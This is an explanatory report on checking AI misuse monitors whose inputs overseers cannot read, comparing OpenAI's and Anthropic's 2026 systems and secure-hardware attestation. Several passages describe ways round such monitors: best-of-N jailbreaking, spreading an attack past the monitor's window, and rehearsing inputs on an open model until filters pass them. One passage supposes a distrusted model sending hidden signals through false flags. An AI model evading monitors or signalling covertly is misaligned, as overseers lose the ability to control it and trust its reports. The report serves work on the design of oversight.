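# Overseeing an AI monitor whose inputs the overseers may not see

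## Why an AI monitor's inputs may be closed to its overseers

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads a stream of data, such as conversations, payment records or medical notes, and flags items that seem to break a stated rule. Organisations use monitors because there is too much data for people to read. A monitor misses some violations and flags some harmless items. Its overseers, the people answerable for its accuracy and conduct, would normally find these mistakes by reading some of the same data. In a growing number of settings they are not allowed to, because the data belongs to someone else and a contract or law bars them from seeing it.

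A current example is the monitor that the AI developer Anthropic runs to detect serious misuse of its models, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen a user's credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which a bank that uses the models keeps the conversation logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic operates the detection. If the bank chooses fully automated review, no Anthropic employee reads the conversations, flagged or not. The monitor produces an alert record, which reports a flag without the underlying text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, confirms that these records contain neither prompts nor responses. So Anthropic, which built the monitor and would have to repair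 it, cannot see the conversations the monitor judged correctly or incorrectly unless the bank decides to share them.

### The parties and the reasons for secrecy

In this arrangement, the bank holds the data and Anthropic's staff are the overseers. Often another company owns the machines. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, distinguish the provider of an AI service from the operator of the infrastructure it runs on, and want user data hidden from both. They acknowledge that a provider that sees none of this data has trouble monitoring for safety or working out why something failed. The people the data describes, here the bank's clients and employees, seldom have a say in the arrangement.

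The same roles exist in other settings. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible therapy app where the model's owner has to check that replies meet quality guidelines without seeing the replies or the user's messages. In a lawsuit, one side may use a monitor to pick out the documents it must hand over, and its opponent has to rely on that selection without reading the rest.

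Restrictions on seeing a monitor's inputs differ mostly in who can lift them. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, is a contract term that the two sides could agree to change. Customers insist on it partly because their data is sensitive. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research among the things its customers handle. Anthropic heard a more practical complaint, that every additional vendor trusted with data means notifying clients and updating contracts.

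A hospital or bank generally cannot waive medical or financial confidentiality, because it owes that duty to its patients or clients. Legal privilege, which protects what a client tells a lawyer, belongs to the client, and showing the material to an outsider can end the protection. A government can clear an individual to read state secrets, but it clears only people who need them for their work, which excludes most of the engineers who build monitors.

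Images of child sexual abuse are the extreme case. Possessing them is a crime in most countries regardless of consent, so an engineer cannot collect a test set the way one would for spam. But the law also requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind, so it keeps flagged images for human review even when the customer has zero data retention.

The available remedies depend on why the inputs are closed. A cleared official can read a classified file on everyone else's behalf, and a contract can name an outside reviewer, but neither a clearance nor a contract gives an engineer access to a folder of illegal images.

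### How people ordinarily check a monitor

The ordinary way to check a monitor is to draw a random sample of the items it screened and have a person read each one and label it as a violation or as harmless, without looking at the monitor's decision. Someone then compares the labels with the monitor's flags and counts the disagreements. Engineers read the errors, look for what they have in common, change the monitor and repeat the check.

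Overseers who cannot read the conversations cannot label them either. The other steps are still partly possible. A program can pick conversations at random inside the bank's storage without anyone seeing them, and overseers can still do the counting if they get labels from somewhere else. Secrecy hinders diagnosis most. A count of 40 missed conversations does not explain why the monitor missed them, but an engineer who could read them might notice that most were in Portuguese, and would then know what to fix.

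Professional auditors assume they will have access to what they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as outside verification that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This means things the company holds, such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. Customer conversations under zero data retention are harder to audit because the company itself has no access to share.

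The customer, who holds the data, can fill some of the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and many customers in regulated industries want their own staff to do it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. But a bank's reviewers, for example, see what the monitor flagged and have no particular reason to read the rest. They also aren't neutral, because some flags will concern the bank's own employees, and the bank may prefer that nobody outside hears about them.

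### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 160 of the harmful ones and misses 40. It wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so it raises about 1,160 flags in all.

Recall is the share of true violations that the monitor flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are true violations, here 160 out of 1,160, or about 14%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, here 1,000 out of 999,800, or about 0.1%. About six flags in seven are wrong, even though the monitor rarely flags a harmless conversation, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to one. Flagging about 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 1,000 false flags, compared with 160 correct ones.

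Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. This monitor is right about 99.90% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.98% of the time.

Now take the position of overseers who may not read the conversations. They see 1,160 flags, perhaps with a little more attached; OpenAI, for example, receives an alert's category and severity. Write H for the number of harmful conversations, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. What the overseers know is

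1,160 = r × H + f × (1,000,000 − H)

which is one equation with three unknowns. Very different situations satisfy it:

| Situation | Harmful conversations | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 200 | 160 | 1,000 | 80% | 14% |
| Weak monitor | 200 | 10 | 1,150 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Much more harm than anyone thinks | 16,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 1% | 14% |

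The overseers cannot tell from the flag count alone whether a monitor catches four in five harmful conversations or one in twenty.

Suppose next that the bank's staff read all 1,160 flagged conversations and report honestly. Their report would expose the weak monitor, because only 10 of its flags are correct. It would not distinguish the running example from the situation with 16,000 harmful conversations, since 160 flags are correct in both. Reading flags measures precision, but to measure recall somebody has to find out what is in the 998,840 conversations that the monitor let through.

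Even with open data, that is slow work. A random sample of a thousand unflagged conversations would reveal the severe failure in the table's last row, since about 16 of them would be harmful. Detecting smaller differences in recall takes far more reading. If the monitor caught the same 160 harmful conversations in both cases, about one unflagged conversation in 25,000 would be harmful at 80% recall, and about one in 6,200 at 50%. Most samples of a thousand would contain no harmful conversations in either case, so reviewers could not use them to tell the two apart.

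The example also simplifies by treating each conversation separately. Both companies stress that serious misuse may show only when related interactions are read together. A flag may then apply to a pattern across many interactions, so what counts as one violation or one miss becomes a matter of judgement.

### Four separate questions

People want to know more than the error rates of a monitor they cannot inspect. They have four questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

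Overseers may not know whether the agreed monitor ran, because engineers may have tested one version while a cheaper or older one screens the live traffic. Bluemke and colleagues raise the same concern about audited models in general, noting that someone who receives a model's predictions has reason to ask whether they come from the model the auditor examined.

Overseers who can't see a monitor's inputs may not know whether it ran on all the data. A bank that keeps its own logs could leave some out or change them before the monitor reads them. Bluemke and colleagues call the general form of this the edit problem. Whoever stores information can alter it before sending it on, and the recipient cannot tell. A reader of *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, objected that parties could too easily tamper with data they submit themselves, and wanted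 the checking system to query the data centre directly. Direct queries would help with altered logs, but would not find conversations that the bank's employees held on some other system.

One of the four questions is how often the monitor errs, as measured by its recall, precision and false positive rate. It is the only one that the ordinary sample-and-read check was designed to answer.

The data holder is the party most concerned that the monitor might look for something it should not. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains that a monitor comparing conversations with a written description is the same system whether the description reads "bioweapon synthesis" or "political affiliation", and that the monitored party cannot see the description. As a result, according to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, monitored parties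 have no technical means of checking that the stated scope of the monitoring is the real one, and have to trust a contract.

The same LessWrong reader described a subtler version of the scope problem. A model that one side does not trust could use its flags as a code. It might raise a false alarm whenever it sees that a company has adopted a certain training technique, and the alarm would look like an ordinary mistake and be dropped on appeal. The reader thought this might be tolerable because each flag carries so little information. That seems right for a monitor that returns only one yes or no, but a monitor that raises 1,000 false flags in every million conversations leaves more room for such a code.

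The four questions are independent, so a monitor can do well on one and badly on another. Secure hardware can give good evidence that the agreed software ran, but that software may still catch only 5% of the cases it should. A monitor that catches nearly every weapons request might also search for union organisers.

### The recursive oversight problem

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains why sending a trusted person to read the data and report back does not fully solve the problem. The copy problem is that once a person has received information, little besides law and custom limits what they do with it. The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence shown at the door of a bar proves the holder's age but also reveals their address. A trusted third party can ease both problems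 by seeing everything and passing on only what others need, but it then knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. An auditor who reads the bank's conversations to measure recall learns the bank's secrets, and so does anyone who checks the auditor's work in the same way.

Privacy limits can apply to automated watchers as well as to people. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) is about services that audit AI agents' actions. To judge whether an action is authorised, such a service must consider who requested it, what the request permits and how the action uses earlier information, all of which people express in private language. The paper therefore requires the service to reach its verdict without readable text or a decryption key.

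Institutions have long dealt with the need to audit auditors by adding another layer of oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Such a body makes abuse riskier for the auditor, but it does not reduce the number of people who have seen the data, and it does not help where the law bars the first auditor from looking.

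Trask and colleagues propose an alternative called structured transparency, in which information flows according to rules set in advance about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, as is the bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The dog is a fair model of an AI monitor, except that the dog's handlers can open the bag afterwards to check whether it was right.

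Their framework has five components, and each has a counterpart in the bank's case:

- Input privacy means that the monitor can process the conversations while Anthropic's staff learn nothing of them.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the alert records to the conversations.
- Input verification gives the overseers grounds to believe that the logs are genuine.
- Output verification gives both sides grounds to believe that the processing was what they agreed on.
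- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement, for instance by adding a new category to the search.

The framework has no separate component for accuracy. It covers accuracy under output verification, its most hopeful component. Trask and colleagues observe that a verifier ordinarily has to examine the data, as a tax inspector has to see the cash flows. They argue that, with the right technical tools, an auditor could instead run targeted tests on hidden data, such as a search for patterns of fraud, and learn only the results, with assurance that the tests ran correctly. They regard this as a solution to the recursion.

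A program can run some tests without anyone reading a record, such as checking whether the monitor scored every conversation or whether a lender's model approves two groups of applicants at different rates. But deciding whether a conversation is harmful takes judgement, and the monitor exists to make that judgement. A test program that could make it reliably would be a better monitor, and somebody would have to measure its error rate on the same closed data. Letting an auditor run tests without seeing the data therefore solves the problem of access, but it doesn't settle where the correct labels will come from.

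## How OpenAI and Anthropic screen business data their staff cannot read

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a monitor for business customers whose conversations the AI company's employees may not read. OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's, which the bank example above is based on, is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems compare conversations from different times and different accounts, which the companies' earlier screening under zero data retention could not do.

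### Why screening one request at a time misses attacks

Providers also screen text under zero data retention. A customer's request has to pass through the provider's computers for the model to answer it, so a program can check the request and the reply for signs of misuse. The program then discards both, so it cannot use them when checking later requests.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

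Other attacks are also hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Hundreds of near-copies are hard to explain innocently, though any one of them is just an odd request. Theft of a customer's credentials is even harder to spot because, as Help Net Security points out, each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

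A monitor can't connect events across time unless it keeps something from the earlier ones, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research observes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could keep a score for each request and delete the text. Anthropic already kept its safety classifiers' results under its older zero-retention contracts. But the first conversation in Houze's example would probably be scored as harmless, and that score would be little help in assessing the second. Both companies concluded that they need to keep the text itself for a while, which zero data retention was supposed to prevent.

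### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic at first chose monitoring over zero retention. From June 9, 2026, organisations that wanted its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let it store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. By default, no Anthropic employee could read them. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged data after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

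That rule let Anthropic's reviewers read a flagged conversation and decide whether the monitor had been right, which gave the company correct labels, at least for flagged conversations. The Batch's article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, would not run its verified tests because that meant exposing the questions. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business if competitors did not follow, but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

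OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19 and promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. In its post, OpenAI criticised unnamed providers for making customers hand over sensitive content for safety monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

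Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as backing away under pressure from enterprises. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of large American banks. The system was not ready, so the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. It presumably ran the models for those customers without the cross-session monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

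OpenAI began rolling out its system to customers on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. Anthropic's system reached public beta in November. The 30-day requirement still applies to every model of this class, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Eligible customers can now meet it with their own storage.

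The two companies' approaches are now much closer than they were in August. Gogia said then that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since also given up the content for customers who choose its new system.

### Private Safety Processing, step by step

Suppose someone at a bank, or using a bank employee's stolen key, asks the first of Houze's two questions. OpenAI's model answers, and a safety classifier checks the exchange. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system keeps the exchange if the classifier refers it for further review or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage, set to expire after 30 days. The bank must configure that storage so that nothing deletes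 the record early. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy.

If the second question arrives a week later and the system stores that exchange as well, OpenAI's software can read the two together. When it finds a pattern that looks like an attack, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the bank receives the full alert. The bank's security staff investigate using their own records. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, and its employees still get no access to the text. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

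Houze's two questions are dangerous because each looks innocent, so the classifier may not refer either of them. If it refers neither, and the system samples one exchange in ten at random (an invented figure), the chance that it stores both is one in a hundred. A classifier that refers anything faintly suspicious would be much more likely to catch both, but the system would have to store more exchanges. The number of slow attacks the system catches therefore depends on how readily the first stage refers exchanges, as well as on how well the later stage connects them.

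The design partly addresses the edit problem, because OpenAI's system writes the record and the bank cannot simply leave a conversation out. The bank could still delete the record from its own storage, but an index entry without a matching record should reveal the deletion.

Convective reports that if the customer turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. That wording suggests that a customer who leaves the option off is relying mainly on the access rules of its storage. In either case, software has to decrypt the text to screen it. The Batch's article distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic both make the promise about employees.

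OpenAI's promise has exceptions beyond the suspected child abuse images that it keeps for human review. In its current documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice in advance. It can do this in two ways:

- Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI stores content on infrastructure that it manages, in encrypted form, and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.
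- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, the company may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

Safety Retention is the closest either system comes to letting staff read a suspected customer's data. But OpenAI has to warn the customer first, and the documentation describes retention from that point on, so it may not help with earlier conversations.

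### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Anthropic's system sends the same exchange to the bank's account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data". Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Software then analyses a rolling window of the bank's traffic. Anthropic mentions no sampling at this stage, so its monitor may have more to compare than OpenAI's does. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not said how long the window is or justified the 30-day retention period. An attacker who knew the window's length could spread the steps of an attack over a longer period.

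When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it writes an alert record, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect the record from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that already gathers the bank's other security alerts. The record leaves out the conversation text, so an investigator at the bank has to read the stored conversations to find out what happened.

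Anthropic's account of the process ends with flags going to the customer, whose people "take it from there". In the announcement, Anthropic does not explain whether it also learns of the flag, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious one. It still has some means of stopping misuse, because the new monitoring is added to its existing screening of individual requests. But unlike OpenAI, it has not said that it can act on a cross-session alert.

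A customer has to choose customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer who holds the key can audit its use and remove Anthropic's access. The audit would show the bank when software used the key, but not what the software was looking for. Removing access would presumably also prevent the monitor from reading the data.

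Some data falls outside the arrangement. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its systems to block features that the zero-retention terms do not cover. For example, if a developer at the bank uploads a document through the file-storage feature, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the bank has set. Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement also excludes flagged content and legal holds, and the company's documentation mentions retention rules that apply "regardless of arrangement". Customers of the new system would want to know how far those rules reach.

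Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider, which sometimes runs the monitor instead of Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. This leaves Anthropic further removed from its own monitor. If the monitor on Bedrock were out of date or badly configured, Amazon would be the one able to notice.

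| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | Customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's under Private Retention | Customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it turns this on | Customer, if it turns this on |
| What the monitor compares | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | A rolling window of traffic |
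| Who receives the alert | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer gets a Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Who acts on the alert | OpenAI can act against the account | Customer; Anthropic has not described a role for itself |
| When the provider's staff may read text | Suspected child abuse images, other legal duties, Safety Retention, or when the customer shares it | When the customer has not chosen fully automated review, or decides to share |

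### What the companies have published as evidence

Neither company's announcement gave a recall, precision or false positive rate, or the number of flags a typical customer should expect. Pogorelec's account of Anthropic's public beta omits these figures too. A bank deciding in the autumn of 2026 whether to adopt one of these systems could learn from these sources how the data moves, but not how often the monitor is right.

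According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, by early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the specific criteria its systems use to classify something as a cyberattack or unsafe. Without those criteria, the scope of the screening remains an open question.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web remarked in August that until the paper came out, nobody outside the company could check its central claim that the system traces patterns while no employee reads the text. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the paper for details of Private Retention. Outside experts can look for weaknesses in a published design, but no document written by the provider can establish that the software running on the bank's records is the software it describes.

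Gogia makes much the same point in CBINEWS's article. Security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible, but verification is the hard part.

At least some people at OpenAI agree that customers should not have to depend on promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes encryption and remote attestation (signed evidence from the hardware of which software it loaded) as stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali calls this an open area of exploration and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Neither company mentioned attestation in its launch announcement.

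OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduces outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Private Safety Processing would be a natural subject for them, but the programme's summary refers to monitoring systems only in general. Even embedded assessors could not read conversations that OpenAI itself cannot read.

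### Handing the alerts to the customer

The main argument for the design is that a person must review serious flags, and often only the customer's own staff are allowed to. Anthropic names privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as material with strict rules about who may see it. Companies that handle such material already employ people with the training and authority to read it. Many also monitor their own employees for insider threats, so reviewing alerts about AI use extends a job they already do.

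The customer's staff also know things that a provider's reviewer would not. If an alert concerns questions about breaking into a server, someone at the bank can find out in a few minutes whether the person asking works on the team that tests the bank's defences. An Anthropic employee might not be able to tell, even with the full transcript. If a stolen key caused the alert, the bank is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate.

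Keeping the text away from the provider protects it from curious employees and also leaves the provider with less to hand over in a lawsuit. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never kept their data. The Batch's article points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

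The design works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. Suppose the managers of a small company use a model to plan an extortion campaign. The monitor flags the conversations and alerts the company, where one of those managers may receive the alert. The managers hold the conversations and decide who can read them, and they now know they have been flagged. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI at least learns the alert's category and severity and can cut off the company's access, but it must either act without reading the evidence or ask the managers for it. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether anyone outside the customer's company would learn of the alert.

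Neither company answered this objection directly when it announced its system. Both restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which is a partial answer because a large bank with its own regulators is unlikely to be a front for extortionists. That assumption is reasonable for Wells Fargo, but it becomes weaker as the companies extend the systems to more customers, and it does not cover a department head at a respectable firm who would prefer that an alert be dropped. OpenAI's power to impose Safety Retention is another partial answer, limited by the warning OpenAI has to give.

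The second drawback is that the monitor becomes harder to improve. Under Anthropic's June rule, its reviewers could have read flagged conversations and worked out what the false alarms had in common. Now the bank's staff learn which flags were wrong, and neither company's announcement requires them to tell anyone. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also does not train its classifiers on the stored conversations, so the monitor cannot learn from them automatically.

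Providers are likely to hear more about false alarms than about correct alarms or missed attacks. A bank that loses access because of a false alarm has a strong reason to appeal to OpenAI and share the conversation. It has little reason to report a correct alarm, and it cannot report an attack that neither it nor the monitor noticed. Anthropic may hear even less, because a bank can close a false alert without needing anything from the company. Gogia's summary of OpenAI's scheme is that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it, and this applies to Anthropic's scheme too.

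For the bank's staff, most of that burden would be false alarms, which would make up about six in every seven alerts if the monitor performed like the one in the example. They would complain about the volume, and the provider could respond by making the monitor less sensitive. That would reduce false alarms but probably let more real attacks through. Neither company explained in its announcement how anyone would notice the additional missed attacks. OpenAI's sampling policy may preserve some of the material needed to check, since it can select exchanges that the classifier passed as harmless, but someone with permission to read those exchanges would still have to label them.

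## Proving which monitor ran with secure hardware

Tetali proposed remote attestation as a stronger guarantee than policy. It would let a bank check which monitor is reading its conversations. The monitor runs in a secure enclave, a region of a chip whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. If the two sides have also agreed on what the monitor may look for, the signed statement can help show that the monitor kept to that agreement.

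### How an enclave works

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines for different customers and can read the memory of all of them. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, whether an employee or an intruder, can copy whatever a monitor on that server is reading.

A processor with an enclave encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space but can read only encrypted data. Gloria Z writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary programs.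 Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation.

Encryption keeps the operator out of the enclave, but overseers also need to know what software is inside it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes and records a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Engineers call the recorded hash the measurement. Each chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer, and it signs the measurement with that key or one that depends on it, producing a signed report called the attestation.

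An attestation can also cover a particular result. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a public program f that takes an input x and some secret data s and produces an output r = f(x, s). The enclave signs two values:

- m, the measurement of f
- d = Hash(x, r), a hash of the input and output together

Anyone who has x and r can recompute d, and anyone who has the code of f can recompute m. If both match and the signature is valid, f produced r from x, and the person checking has learned nothing about s. Overseers who aren't allowed to read the bank's conversations couldn't recompute d, because the conversations are part of x. The program would have to sign a separate hash of the log, which the overseers could compare with the hash the bank recorded when it stored the log.

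### Checking an attestation

WhatsApp offers a working example. Its Private Processing feature summarises users' messages on Meta's servers, inside enclaves that Meta should be unable to look into. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, lists what the user's phone verifies before it sends anything. The main checks are these:

1. The signature leads back to the chip maker. The phone carries AMD's root key and follows a chain of certificates from that key to the individual chip.
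2. The chip's firmware is recent enough. The phone has a list of minimum versions, because older ones have known weaknesses.
3. The report is fresh. The phone sends a random number, called a nonce, and the report has to contain it. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old report.
4. The report contains the public key of the current connection, so the data goes to the enclave that signed the report and not to another machine.
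5. The measurements are on the approved list. Meta submits the hash of each software release to a log that Cloudflare maintains and that allows additions but no deletions. The phone rejects anything that is missing from the log or that Meta has revoked.

The fifth check is of little use to an overseer unless they know what software the approved hash identifies. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source code with the same tools and get an identical file. The hash then corresponds to code that people can read. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm and many developers instead rely on a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, to certify that a program was built from its source code.

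Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private, so outsiders get only their hashes. That may be acceptable for a tool that summarises messages, but a monitor's prompt may be where the provider describes what to flag. With only a hash, the bank could confirm that the prompt was the same as last week's, but not whether political affiliation was among the things to flag.

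### Signing the scope in advance

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes that both sides sign a plan before the monitor runs. The plan specifies the monitor's inputs, steps and outputs. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype of the same idea. In the bank's case it would work as follows:

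1. One side drafts the plan and the other edits it, much as lawyers negotiate a contract. The plan names the model and includes the exact code and the policy that questions must satisfy, for instance that they concern cyberattacks or stolen credentials. Both sides sign it.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and keeps the other, which decrypts.
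3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key as it takes place, and stores only the encrypted version, which it cannot read.
4. The provider submits a monitoring question, such as whether any user has asked how to switch off security software. An input filter compares the question with the agreed policy and marks it valid or invalid.
5. If the question is valid, an open model, whose weights both sides can download and examine, reads the decrypted conversations and answers it. The prototype's example uses a version of Google's Gemma 4.
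6. An output filter searches the answer for personal information, withholds counts that cover too few people, and checks the rest against the policy. Only then does the provider see the result, which the plan can restrict to a single yes or no.

In the prototype's own, milder example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The company receives only the totals.

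Suppose the provider now wants to find employees who are discussing a union. If it submits that question, the input filter should reject it before the model evaluates it. A permanent record shows that the filter rejected a question but omits the wording, so the bank would learn of the attempt but not what the provider asked.

The provider could instead ask to change the policy, which requires the bank's signature. The bank can refuse, but a provider with a popular model could make the wider plan a condition of service. The change doesn't require signatures from the bank's employees, whose conversations would be affected.

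Secretly altering the software should fail as well. The altered version has a different measurement, so it would not pass attestation. The decryption key is also tied to the original software on that chip, so the altered version could not decrypt the stored conversations. This protection also makes legitimate updates harder, because an improved monitor could not read logs that the provider had encrypted for the old one unless the plan included a way to transfer them.

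The provider's best option is probably to ask a question that sounds permissible but catches more messages than it should. It might ask for messages in which staff "coordinate in secret against company systems or management". In the prototype, a language model decides whether a question fits the policy, so the limits on scope depend on that model's judgement. Because the model is open, the provider can try thousands of wordings on its own copy and submit one that the model approves. An attacker on the monitored side can also use a copy to test conversations until the model fails to flag them.

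*Auditor in a box* suggests two defences against such rehearsed inputs. The plan could list several models, one of which would be chosen at random for each run, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also install its own filter, which the other side cannot inspect. Because these filters would put unexamined code next to the bank's data, the proposal would allow them only to read data and return very small outputs.

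Nobody has yet tested either defence against a determined opponent. The prototype runs complete plans in a real enclave, but its creators warn that no adversary has tried to break it and that the demonstration, where anyone can sign in as both parties, does not secure users' data. The prototype shows that engineers can build the sequence of steps with existing hardware, but not how well the input filter would withstand a provider trying to get around it.

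Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses a language model in an enclave as an auditor that answers an outsider's questions about a confidential dataset or codebase. Rowstron argues that zero-knowledge proofs, the main cryptographic alternative, suit precise algebraic conditions much better than questions about what code or text means. The attestation shows that the agreed model gave the answer, but the outsider still has to decide whether to believe the model.

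### Attaching test results to the software in use

Even with an honest provider, engineers may test one version of a monitor and deploy another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that ties a test result to the exact model that produced it. The procedure is designed for AI models in general and would suit a monitor well.

The model's owner encrypts the model for an enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test questions and scoring code for the same enclave. Neither sees what the other has sent. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, along with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the test material and the result. The attestation goes into a public log. Later, when a customer uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and each reply includes evidence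 of the match.

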